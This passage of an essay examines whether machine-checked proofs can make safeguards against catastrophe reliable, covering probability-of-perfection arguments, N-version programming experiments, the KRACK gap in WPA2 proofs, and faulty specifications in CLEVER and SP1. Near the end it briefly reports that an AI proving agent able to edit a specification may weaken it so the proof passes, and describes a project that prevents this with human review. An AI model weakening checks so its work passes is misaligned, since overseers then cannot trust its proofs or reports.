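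Dickson expected living things to be much harder. The proposals include DNA synthesis machines with a proof that they cannot produce anything dangerous. To prove that an arbitrary sequence is harmless, someone would have to predict its effects on a human body over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has around 36 trillion cells. The prediction would also need data about the body's initial state. Google scientists had just mapped a millionth of a human brain, which took up 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes. The owner of a machine with a proof would still have to establish that the machine matched the one in the proof, with no manufacturing defects or hidden back doors.

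Omohundro replied that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems whose safety is provable. For example, a DNA synthesiser can reject any sequence without a digital signature from a body that has approved it, so the machine does not have to determine whether the sequence is harmful. The proof then has to cover only the signature check and the sensors that erase the machine's keys if someone tampers with it, which is a far smaller job.

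The sceptics are right that the design moves an error, because the approving body may sign something dangerous and no proof covers its judgement. But people could already make dangerous sequences. In 2024, according to Omohundro, anyone could buy a synthesiser with no controls for a few thousand dollars. The new design would stop people from making unapproved sequences and leave the remaining risk where others could watch it.

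The two also disagreed about whether physics supplies adequate models. Dickson held that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like the complete set of symbolic rules that a prover needs. Omohundro answered that the known laws of particle physics and gravity predict the result of every experiment below about 10¹¹ electronvolts, except in places such as black holes. A chemical bond involves fewer than 10 electronvolts. He added that each branch of engineering has its own models, which experiments and theory connect to those physical laws.

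Others in the discussion objected that nobody can calculate from these laws how water freezes, let alone how a power station behaves. Engineers use a different approximation for each job, fit it to measurements and then overbuild to cover what it leaves out. Omohundro replied that a proof doesn't always need a simulation. A weight on an ideal spring shows what he meant. If the spring has stiffness k and the total energy is E, the energy stored in the spring, ½kx², can never exceed E, so the weight can never be further from its resting point than

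√(2E/k)

This holds for all time as long as nobody pushes the weight and the spring keeps its stiffness, and nobody has to calculate the weight's path to show it. Both conditions are assumptions about the surroundings.

Row-hammer attacks show why complete laws of physics are not enough, because they break the digital model of memory without breaking any of those laws. Omohundro proposed that engineers model the electrical effect behind the attacks and rewrite programs so that they provably never trigger it. That could well work for this attack, now that it is known, but unknown effects are harder to address, and he accepted that designers would have to keep updating their models as knowledge grew. Asked how anyone could prove that a ship won't lose power and hit a bridge, he granted that proofs cannot in general prevent physical failures, though they can put limits on their probability and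 on the damage.

Events since then have supported Omohundro's view of how much effort proofs take. They have tested Dickson's position much less, because he had already accepted that AI would help with proving and said the difficulty lay in modelling and specification. The large proofs of 2026 concern processors, an operating system and a messaging protocol. People designed and documented all of these systems, and none of the proofs required a model of a human body or a foreign government.

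### Where the remaining failures should gather

Let M be the probability that an update fails to meet its specification in a way that disables the safeguard, and let R be the probability of a disabling fault in anything else, chiefly the specification and the assumptions. The probability of error per update is then at most M + R. As proofs improve, M approaches zero, and nearly all remaining failures come from the faults counted in R. Optimists can accept this arithmetic, but sceptics also predict that R will stay roughly the same.

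Suppose, for illustration, that each update has a 9 × 10⁻⁵ chance of a failure that proofs would prevent (M) and a 10⁻⁵ chance of one that they would not (R), and that the two add up without overlap. Proofs would then cut the total to a tenth, and the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 independent updates would fall from 63 percent to 9.5 percent. Better proofs could not lower it further. Because proofs remove most of the error in this example, it would be wrong to say that they only move it. That claim is accurate only if R was most of the total from the start, or if proofs make R grow.

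R could grow in several ways. De Millo and colleagues warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe a system cannot fail remove its redundancy, so the damage is enormous when it does fail. They quoted the designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, who had made no special provision for handling errors because verified programs shouldn't have any. Attackers may also target whatever the proof leaves out. Computer Things' *Formal Methods can't fix everything and that's okay* (2023) defends proving one important module on top of an unproved operating system, as long as bugs in the module would cost more than the proof. But it also notes that attackers spend more on valuable targets, and a safeguard against catastrophe is a very valuable target. Finally, cheap proofs may lead people to release more updates. Ten times as many updates, each with a 10⁻⁵ chance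 of error, would bring the chance of a failure back to 63 percent.

There is some evidence that errors concentrate in what the proofs don't cover, as sceptics expect. Paulson mentions a study of C compilers that found bugs in the unverified parts of CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, and takes this to suggest that bugs do not turn up in verified code. Optimists would expect the same result, so it doesn't favour either side. The sceptics' own prediction is that as proofs cover more of each system, total failures per update should fall for a while and then level off, with wrong specifications and false assumptions causing nearly all that remain.

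## The case that a proof buys a probability, not certainty

Engineers who assess nuclear protection systems and aircraft controls estimate how likely a system is to fail. They treat an accepted proof as evidence, along with test results, the quality of the design and the record of similar systems. On this view, optimists and sceptics disagree mainly about the probability that a safeguard with an accepted proof still has a disabling fault. Assessors are interested in proofs because testing cannot demonstrate anything close to the reliability that critical systems need.

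### How long a test would have to run

The most quoted requirement in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation (10⁻⁹ per hour). This is less extreme than it sounds. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) estimate about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

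In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to measure a very low failure rate by testing. If the probability of failure in a ten-hour flight is 10⁻⁹, the mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Engineers testing a single copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

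A test without any failures takes just as long to become convincing. Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees the system run for t₀ hours without failing. Littlewood and Strigini show that the probability of its surviving another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. To have an even chance of surviving a billion more hours, it must already have run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

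Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help much, because the faults that cause frequent failures turn up early and those that rarely cause failures remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and they think operation alone can give confidence that it hasn't only if the repaired system runs for a long time. A safeguard that gets ten updates a year runs each version for about 880 hours.

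An assessor could instead look at the record of past updates. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule, someone with no prior opinion of a development method that has succeeded n times out of n should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 10,000 good updates, the chance that the next one is bad is still about 10⁻⁴. Reaching 10⁻⁶ from the record alone would take about a million good updates, which is 250 years at CrowdStrike's pace and 100,000 years at ten a year.

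Butler and Finelli found one exception, which matters for safeguards. A flight-control program handles about ten inputs a second, but an emergency shutdown system may face a real demand only once a month. If each simulated demand takes a tenth of a second, engineers can cut the testing time from 1.14 million years to 16 days. Butler and Finelli warn that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, so the gain would be smaller in practice. Someone must also establish that the simulated demands resemble real ones and that the program checking the responses is correct, both of which are difficult when the catastrophe has never happened.

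### Evidence that a system will never fail

Software with no faults never fails, however long it runs. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) argued that because good engineering practice and proofs aim to remove faults altogether, they are evidence for a "probability of perfection" rather than direct evidence for any particular failure rate above zero.

This difference is large for a safeguard meant to last. Suppose a safeguard faces one demand a month for 1,000 years, or 12,000 demands. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each demand, the chance of at least one failure is 70 percent and keeps rising with further demands. If the safeguard has a 99 percent chance of being perfect, the chance of failure is at most 1 percent over any period, provided that nobody changes the safeguard and that its hardware and surroundings stay as the designers assumed.

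Tests can further reduce the probability of a remaining fault, but they do little for faults that rarely show up, so confidence that those are absent has to come almost entirely from the proof. Suppose an assessor has read the proof and thinks there is a 1 percent chance of a remaining fault. If such a fault would show up on one demand in a thousand, 10,000 simulated demands without a failure reduce that probability to about one in two million. If it would show up on one demand in a million, the same tests reduce it only to 0.99 percent.

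In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini objected that a proof may contain a mistake, and that an assessor who discovers one learns nothing about how often the system fails, which could be almost never or all the time. They expected better techniques to greatly reduce this problem, but not the mismatch between a formal description and the real product. They thought proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but did not yet do so for any. That last claim is harder to maintain after the proofs of 2026, at least for properties like the absence of crashes. In 2011 they complained that nobody collected figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. An assessor needs those figures to turn a proof into a probability.

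### Programs that fail together

Hardware engineers build very reliable systems from less reliable parts by using several of each. If three computers vote and each independently gives a wrong answer once in a million runs, two or more will be wrong in the same run about three times in 10¹² runs. In the 1970s computer scientists proposed doing the same with software, an approach called N-version programming. Separate teams would write the same program, and the system would use the majority answer. The promised reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

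Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities, told not to discuss the work, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

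Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of cases. But *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, when about 127 would be expected if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Four students had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is untrue at limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Each fault that Knight and Leveson found in several programs had been made by students from both universities.

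Voting still helped. The average program failed on about 700 cases in a million, and the average group of three failed on about 40. But if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on about one.

Programs can fail together even if their programmers made no mistake in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and two programs each fail on a tenth of the hard ones and on none of the rest. Each has a failure probability of 10⁻³. Multiplying these gives 10⁻⁶ as the probability that both fail. But if they fail independently on the hard inputs, the true probability is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher.

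Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and several former students criticised the experiment for using classroom programmers, a small task and too little testing. They cited their own study of six programs, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that voting depends on whether failures coincide, and that different-looking faults can cause failures on the same inputs. They found no evidence that the rival study had tested independence. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the programs little room to differ. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later analysed 20 programs developed by a method close to the critics' own and also rejected independence.

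Knight and Leveson had the stronger case in this dispute, partly because they claimed so little. Their result covered one program, and they never said that N-version programming doesn't work. They left open whether professionals would share fewer mistakes, but the results from their most experienced participants gave little reason to expect it. One participant with more than ten years of professional scientific programming experience wrote a version whose faults coincided with those of a student who had never worked as a programmer.

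AI has since made extra versions easy to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with the original specification, 23 AI models and three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance test. Two or more of those 48 failed on the same case in 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Taking the majority answer from groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68 percent of the possible groups never failed. Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson had thought that none of their joint failures came from defects in the specification.

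In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested voting among five AI-written programs on 224 programming-contest problems. Voting achieved 44 percent of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently, and less than 30 percent when the same model had written all five. A second AI-written specification is therefore worth having, but multiplying the two specifications' error rates would understate the chance that both are wrong. The same caution applies to independently written proof checkers, because they might all accept the same false proof.

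Experiments also cannot establish that versions of a very reliable program fail independently. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, they would fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If they actually fail together once in 10⁷ hours, engineers could test for a century, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

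### A backup that may be perfect

Bev Littlewood encountered a different arrangement in the early 1990s while working on the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system ran about 100,000 lines of code, and assessors accepted that it might fail on up to one demand in a thousand. The backup was hard-wired and far simpler, and either system could shut down the reactor alone. Someone might plausibly claim that the backup had no faults, though nobody could claim that of the main system.

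Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, showed that in such a case multiplication is legitimate. Let p_A be the probability that the main system, A, fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let p_B be the probability that the backup, B, is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The reactor stays running when it shouldn't only if both fail, and a perfect backup never fails. So

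P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

= P(A fails | B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)

= p_A × p_B

where the vertical bar means "given that". The bound is cautious, because it treats an imperfect backup as failing every time the main system does.

The last step requires that, once p_A and p_B are known, A's failure on a given demand is independent of whether B, the backup, is imperfect. This holds because B either has a fault or doesn't, so a hard demand can't make it more likely to be imperfect. The corresponding step is wrong for two ordinary programs, because a hard demand makes both more likely to fail. With p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the probability that both A and B fail is at most 10⁻⁵ per demand.

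"Perfect" is a stronger word here than "proved". Littlewood and Rushby point out that a backup with a valid proof can still fail if its specification is wrong, in which case the derivation no longer holds. The proof is evidence that p_B is small, but p_B must include the chance of a bad specification or a false assumption. They leave out random hardware faults for simplicity.

In practice assessors don't know p_A and p_B, and their estimates may be linked. If the main system fails in testing, they may wonder whether the engineers misunderstood the requirements, which would cast doubt on the backup too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C for common-cause failure, assume that in that case both systems are certain to fail, and get

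P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

where P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates for the other cases. With C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Lowering both P_A and P_B to 10⁻⁴ would reduce their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be just above 10⁻⁵.

British assessors often refuse to accept any claimed failure probability below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, and an incident in February 2005 suggests why. Two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that moved fuel between tanks could not send commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the designers had programmed the warning computer to ignore that device's alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby attribute both problems to the same mistaken idea of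 how to judge whether a fuel computer was healthy. A proof that each component met its requirements would not have corrected that mistake.

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, don't assume that the assessors' beliefs are independent. An assessor who is 95 percent confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴, and 90 percent confident that p_B is, can be 85 percent confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. Littlewood and Rushby call this "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Here the doubts of 5 and 10 percent add up to 15 percent, which is a lot for a safeguard against catastrophe.

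The weakest part of this argument is the source of its numbers. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience assessing probabilities of imperfection, and they chose 10⁻² as a cautious figure. Some practitioners refuse to assign probabilities to design faults because they think it invites self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini reply that anyone who prefers one set of engineering practices to another is already judging which makes accidents rarer. Probabilities also let an assessor conclude that the evidence for a system is too weak.

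### When the argument is flawed

The same reasoning applies to any calculation of a tiny risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is correct only if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A now the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

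The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is 10⁻⁹. Suppose the argument looks very solid, with a 10⁻³ chance of a flaw, and that the catastrophe has only a 10⁻³ chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The total probability is then 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. If the scientists lowered their estimate from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹², the total would fall by only about 0.1%.

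A 10⁻³ chance of a flaw may be generous. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals do, and many flawed papers escape retraction. Those rates don't carry over directly to machine-checked proofs, because a checker removes one whole source of error. Ord and colleagues divide soundness into three conditions: the background theory is adequate (T), the model derived from it is adequate (M), and the calculations are correct (K, to avoid a second C). Then

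P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(K)

They suggest that each simple calculation has a 10⁻³ chance of a mistake, which would make an unchecked proof of millions of lines worthless. A proof checker brings P(K) close to 1. If P(T) is 0.9999 and P(M | T) is 0.999, raising P(K) from 0.99 to 1 cuts the chance of a flaw from 1.1 percent to 0.11 percent. Better checking cannot reduce it further, which is the levelling-off that sceptics predict.

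Ord and colleagues argue that a flawed argument for a near-zero risk is more likely to have understated the risk than overstated it, because nearly any other probability is higher. Some chance of a flaw always remains, but they add that a second, independent argument reduces it.

For a safeguard, engineers can also reduce P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is wrong. Suppose the argument for a backup is a proof that it never fails, so P(X | A) = 0. If the proof is wrong, which has probability p_B, disaster still requires the main system to fail, which has probability p_A. The formula then gives at most p_A × p_B, which is Littlewood and Rushby's bound again.

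### One fault or ten thousand

If 10,000 updates all rest on the same argument, a 10⁻³ chance that the argument is flawed should be counted once, because the updates share the flaw. Applying it separately to each update would wrongly make failure seem practically certain. The optimists' bound on the chance of failure is q + n × f, where q is the chance of a disabling latent fault in the trusted base, n is the number of updates and f is the chance of a fresh error in each. If q is 1 percent, n is 10,000 and f is 10⁻⁶, the bound is about 2 percent, half from the latent fault and half from fresh errors.

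Uncertainty about an error rate also behaves like a shared error, because whatever the rate is, it applies to every update. Suppose an assessor is 99 percent sure that the per-update error rate is 10⁻⁶, but thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the whole process is worse than it looks and the rate is 10⁻³. To find the chance of failure over 10,000 updates, the assessor should calculate it separately for each rate and then average the results. A 99 percent chance of a 1 percent risk, plus a 1 percent chance of near-certain failure, gives a total of 2 percent. Averaging the rates first gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and putting that into the compounding formula wrongly gives a 10 percent chance of failure.

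Littlewood and Rushby's C can be read in the same way. It is the probability that the main system and the backup share a fault, which would be present on every demand or on none. Over 10,000 demands on an unchanged system, C therefore counts only once, as does the 1 percent chance that the backup is imperfect, so the risk is at most about 1 percent. Multiplying their per-demand bound of 2 × 10⁻⁵ by the number of demands would overstate this bound as 20 percent. If engineers replaced the backup after every demand, and each new one had its own 1 percent chance of being imperfect, the bound would rise to about 10 percent.

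Whether sharing a trusted base is an advantage depends on the consequences of a failure. Suppose 10,000 updates each have a 1 percent chance of being bad. On average 100 will be bad, whether the errors are independent or shared. If the errors are independent, the actual number will almost certainly be close to 100. If one shared error would make every update bad, there is a 99 percent chance that none are bad and a 1 percent chance that all 10,000 are. The shared error is a much better risk if the first failure is irreversible. It may be worse if the same base protects a thousand power stations that could otherwise help one another after an accident, because they would all have the fault at the same time. A backup built on a different base would limit the damage, provided its designers had not made the same mistake, as students at two universities did with their cosines.

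## How often specifications are wrong

A proof checker cannot tell whether a specification is correct, so any estimate of P(S), the specification's share of the residual risk, needs other evidence. The optimists' case depends on fewer than about one in 20,000 new specifications containing a disabling mistake. Sceptics expect such mistakes to stay as common as they have been. In 2011, assessors complained that nobody collected figures on how often they occur. Studies published in 2026 provide some, mostly for small programs.

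### Four kinds of fault

Suppose the pump interlock's specification assumes that the temperature never exceeds 80 degrees, and requires the pump to be off whenever it does. Every program meets this specification, even one that does nothing, because the assumption rules out the only case the requirement covers. Logicians call a theorem that holds for this reason vacuous. Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI system that produced a vacuous theorem when translating into Lean the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system declared x to be a natural number, and because no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, the translated claim was provable.

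Another common fault is a missing requirement, such as one for what the pump should do when the sensor's cable breaks. The Wi-Fi protocol WPA2 had such a fault for more than a decade.

A property may also be weaker than its name suggests. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) describes a condition called MaxCorrect for a program that should find the largest number in a list. The condition requires only that the answer is not negative, so a program that always answers 0 meets it, even for the list 5, 3, 7. The no-crash theorems about 123 open-source libraries have a milder form of this weakness. Each covers only the fixed sequence of calls in one fuzz test, and does not apply to programs that call the library in a different order. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) proposes test programs that allow call sequences of any length, but it is harder to prove anything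 about these programs.

Finally, a specification can be a correct statement of the wrong aim. Researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the software etcd implements Raft, a protocol that keeps several computers in agreement. According to Tolmach and Klaus, Claude returned more or less the description in the original Raft paper. That description passed every check but had little to do with etcd. The pump's specification could have the same fault. If the pump cools a reactor, switching it off when it gets hot may cause the accident the interlock is meant to prevent.

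### Two proofs and a gap between them

When a phone joins a network protected by WPA2, the phone and the router exchange four messages, called a handshake, to agree on an encryption key. In 2005 He, Mitchell and colleagues published a proof that this key stays secret even if an attacker tampers with or replays the messages. Other researchers had proved the encryption itself secure, provided a device never reuses a counter value with the same key. Vanhoef (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, notes that the handshake then went more than a decade without an attack, apart from password guessing.

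In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published such an attack, known as KRACK. It made a device reinstall a key, which reset the counter to zero. The device then repeated counter values, so an attacker could decrypt its traffic.

Both theorems were still true. The handshake proof showed that the key stays secret and that the two parties are who they claim to be, and KRACK breaks neither property. But the proof did not model when a device installs the key. The encryption proof assumed that counter values never repeat, and nobody had proved that the handshake ensures this. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) that people had studied the two components closely in isolation, but apparently never together.

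*Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, by the verification specialists at Galois, defends the proofs. It argues that the researchers who wrote them had left this behaviour out on purpose, and that anyone looking for flaws should start with what the proofs don't cover. It also concedes that researchers are tempted to announce that they have "proved this protocol secure", which discourages people from looking for flaws.

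The 802.11 standard itself had the same gap. *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way handshake attacks and analysis of security properties* (2020) found that models of the handshake vulnerable to KRACK violated none of the standard's security requirements. A device could therefore be correctly proven to meet every requirement and still be vulnerable. Adding one property was enough to distinguish vulnerable models from safe ones.

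The original gap affected every device that followed the standard, and repairing it introduced a new error. The IEEE, which publishes the standard, adopted a countermeasure slightly different from the one Vanhoef and Piessens had proposed, and in 2018 they found variants of the attack that got around both countermeasures. The IEEE then changed the draft standard again. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, built the first model detailed enough to reproduce the attacks, and proved that certain countermeasures stop them. The standard is more than 3,000 pages long, and the model had to include features that look irrelevant to security, such as a power-saving mode. If the model had existed in 2017, it would probably have shown that the first repair was inadequate.

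### Eighty faulty references out of 161

The best measurement of errors in human-written specifications comes from CLEVER, a test for AI models. Each of its 161 small programming problems has an English description and a reference specification that people wrote in Lean. A model writes its own specification from the English and gets credit if it can prove it equivalent to the reference. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three AI agents on all the problems and found faults in 80 of the references. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding.

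In 48 of the 80 faulty references, the creators made a mistake in writing the Lean. Fifteen problems had "A and B" where the creators meant "if A, then B". With that mistake, the pump's specification would require the reading to be above 80 *and* the pump to be off in every cycle, which no controller can achieve on a cool day. Twelve problems had the logical equivalent of misplaced brackets. In most of the other faulty references, the creators had misread the English description.

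In the same study, over several runs, the agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote specifications that counted as valid for 159 of the 161 problems (98.8 percent), but it proved only 67 (41.6 percent) equivalent to the reference. Most of the difference is due to faulty references. On the 80 problems with sound references, 78 specifications were valid and 65 were provably equivalent. The other 13 valid specifications followed a different but defensible reading of the English, often about inputs outside the intended range.

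The agents themselves judged which specifications were valid, although Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's judgements. In a single run with added guidance, Claude failed on 4 of 161 problems, or 2.5 percent. Newer models may do better, but that rate is 500 times the one in 20,000 that optimists need, on problems far simpler than a safeguard. No power station depended on CLEVER, so a rate of one in two is weak evidence about specifications that several experts have reviewed.

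Vempaty and colleagues first repeated an earlier method in which an AI model writes programs in Dafny. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of 1,640 attempts as verified, but 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no postcondition, which is a statement of what the result should be. Only 1.9 percent had one that referred to a definition in a separate specification, though Vempaty and colleagues stress that a postcondition can be useful without such a reference. The prompt they copied had no postconditions, so these figures reflect the method more than the model's ability to write specifications.

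Their own system requires a postcondition tied to a specification. On two sets of problems, 11.48 percent and 14.82 percent of its fully verified programs failed tests withheld from it. A weak specification is the obvious explanation, but a faulty translation from Dafny to Rust or a wrong test could also be responsible. Of the 1,316 programs in the second set that passed the tests, only 535 also passed a stricter set of checks, which included running the postcondition on correct and incorrect answers.

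Many programs therefore seemed correct although their specifications were not good enough. This is harmless until the next update, when the checker may accept a faulty program if engineers have kept the weak specification.

### What the SP1 proofs established

Similar faults have turned up in a commercial product. Succinct Labs' SP1 Hypercube produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly on a RISC-V processor. In October 2025 the company announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had verified 62 processor instructions in Lean. Each theorem should show that any step SP1's equations accept does what the official RISC-V specification prescribes.

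Seven months later, the Ethereum Foundation published a review, *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026), which found complete and correct proofs for 51 of the 62 instructions. Three of the others had no theorem, and six depended on unfinished proofs. Four of those six also had the wrong specification. They load two or four bytes from memory but were compared with an instruction that loads a single byte.

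The theorem for the SLTI instruction was vacuous. A copy-and-paste error from the code for a related instruction made the theorem assume that the same cell contained both 0 and 1, and Lean accepted the proof. SP1 handled SLTI correctly, and the intended theorem was easy to prove once the error was fixed. Until then, an update could have broken SLTI without any proof failing.

The last of the 62, a jump instruction called JALR, had a bug. The RISC-V specification requires the processor to add two numbers and set the last bit of the sum to zero. SP1 skipped the second step. The theorem assumed that the sum was a multiple of four, so it did not cover the inputs where the omission matters. Gunton notes that the bug was outside the project's scope because it could make SP1 reject a correct run but not accept a false one. Standard conformance tests exposed it, and Succinct fixed it in the next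 version.

Six of the 59 theorems, or about one in ten, had a faulty statement, counting JALR's narrow assumption. These came from four mistakes, since each wrong byte count affected two instructions. Each theorem also covers only a single step. The announcement listed the machinery that joins the steps as unverified, much as nobody had verified the connection between WPA2's handshake and its encryption.

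### Ways to check a specification

Engineers can run some specifications as programs and use them as test oracles, or sources of right answers. They give the specification and the product the same input and compare the results. The JALR tests worked this way. A team from Cambridge, Edinburgh, Arm and SRI International did the same for Morello, an Arm prototype processor with built-in memory protection. The team reports on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper that a tool explored the possible paths through each instruction and generated tests for them. The tests revealed bugs in the specification, the implementations and the tools, but none that affected the security that the memory protection provides. Such tests can't reveal disagreements on inputs that engineers don't try, or mistakes that the specification and the product share.

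One way to find errors in a specification is to prove a theorem it should imply, which covers all inputs. The specification of Arm's Morello chip has 62,000 lines, too many to check by reading, but its main security goal is short. Software must not be able to give itself access to more memory than it started with, except through a few defined mechanisms. The team proving this found three faults in the specification that would have violated it, and Arm fixed them before the chip went into production. The main proof took about 24 person-months, after 23 of preparation. For that one goal, people now need to judge a short statement and its definitions instead of every rule in the specification.

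AI-written proofs can benefit from this too. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6* (2026), agents wrote 1.6 million lines of Rocq about a small operating system. Most of the specifications in those lines don't have to be trusted, because an error in one cannot make a false top-level theorem pass. The top-level theorem still has to state the right property. Morello's theorem doesn't cover timing leaks or the physical chip, and the Morello team calls the property it proves the most fundamental one of the design but by no means the only one.

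A specification that is too weak will accept programs it should reject, so engineers can test it by trying to verify deliberately broken programs. If they delete the line that switches the pump off and the proof still succeeds, something is wrong with the specification. The WPA2 researchers did this by checking the standard's requirements against models with a known flaw. This method finds only weaknesses that resemble the faults the engineers thought to plant.

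Vacuous theorems are easier to find automatically. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces methods for detecting them back to 2001 and notes that commercial model checkers, which search a system's possible states for violations, now include them as standard. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a simple version for mathematics, in which a program replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless symbol and reruns the proof. If the proof still works, it never used the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other. The researchers added this check after a formal statement with two contradictory assumptions passed a comparison with the original text. They say none of their checks is perfect. *DafnyCert* (2026), which certifies how strong Dafny specifications are, also cannot rule out every vacuous case.

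Two people or AI systems can also write specifications independently and then try to prove them equivalent. This worked better than the alternatives on CLEVER. Comparing specifications exposed most of the 80 faulty references, and trying to prove programs correct against them exposed only about half. An earlier study that tested the specifications on generated inputs had flagged just 18. But an equivalence proof can be empty as well. CLEVER's theorem has the form

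for every program f: (P(f, x) for all x) if and only if (Q(f, x) for all x)

where P and Q are the two specifications and x is the input. If no program can satisfy either one, both sides are false for every f, and the theorem is true however much P and Q differ. Claude proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues recommend comparing the specifications input by input, or demanding a program that provably meets each.

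Authors working independently may make the same mistake. If a specification has a 1 percent chance of a disabling fault, and a second specification repeats such a fault a tenth of the time, the chance that both contain it is 1 in 1,000. For that chance to fall to one in a million, the second author would have to repeat only one fault in 10,000. Judging by the averages Knight and Leveson reported, when one program in their experiment failed on an input, another chosen at random also failed about one time in fifty.

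An AI agent that writes a proof and can also edit the specification may weaken the specification to make the proof succeed. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes a project that prevents this by barring its proving agents from changing any definition or statement. An agent that cannot prove a goal must explain why and propose one correction, which a person reviews.

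None of these methods can detect that a specification has the wrong aim. A specification for an interlock that wrongly switches off a reactor's cooling could pass every test, imply every theorem its designers thought of, and match a second specification written from the same brief. The mistake would surface only if someone who knows the plant noticed it or if it caused an accident.

### Is one in a million plausible?

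The record of past specifications cannot support a rate that low. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule, even after a thousand specification changes without a disabling fault, the chance that the next change has one would be about one in a thousand.

Combining several checks would still leave some faulty specifications undetected. Suppose one new specification in ten has a fault, as in SP1. The generated tests missed at least 62 of CLEVER's 80 faulty references, and attempts to prove programs correct missed about half. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which AI judges missed a quarter of the failures in AI-written specifications. If these three checks missed faults independently, about 10 percent of faults would escape them all, and the rate would fall from one in ten to one in a hundred. Reaching one in a million would take five rounds of equally good checks, with every check missing faults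 independently of the others. This is only a rough estimate, because the miss rates come from different studies of small problems.

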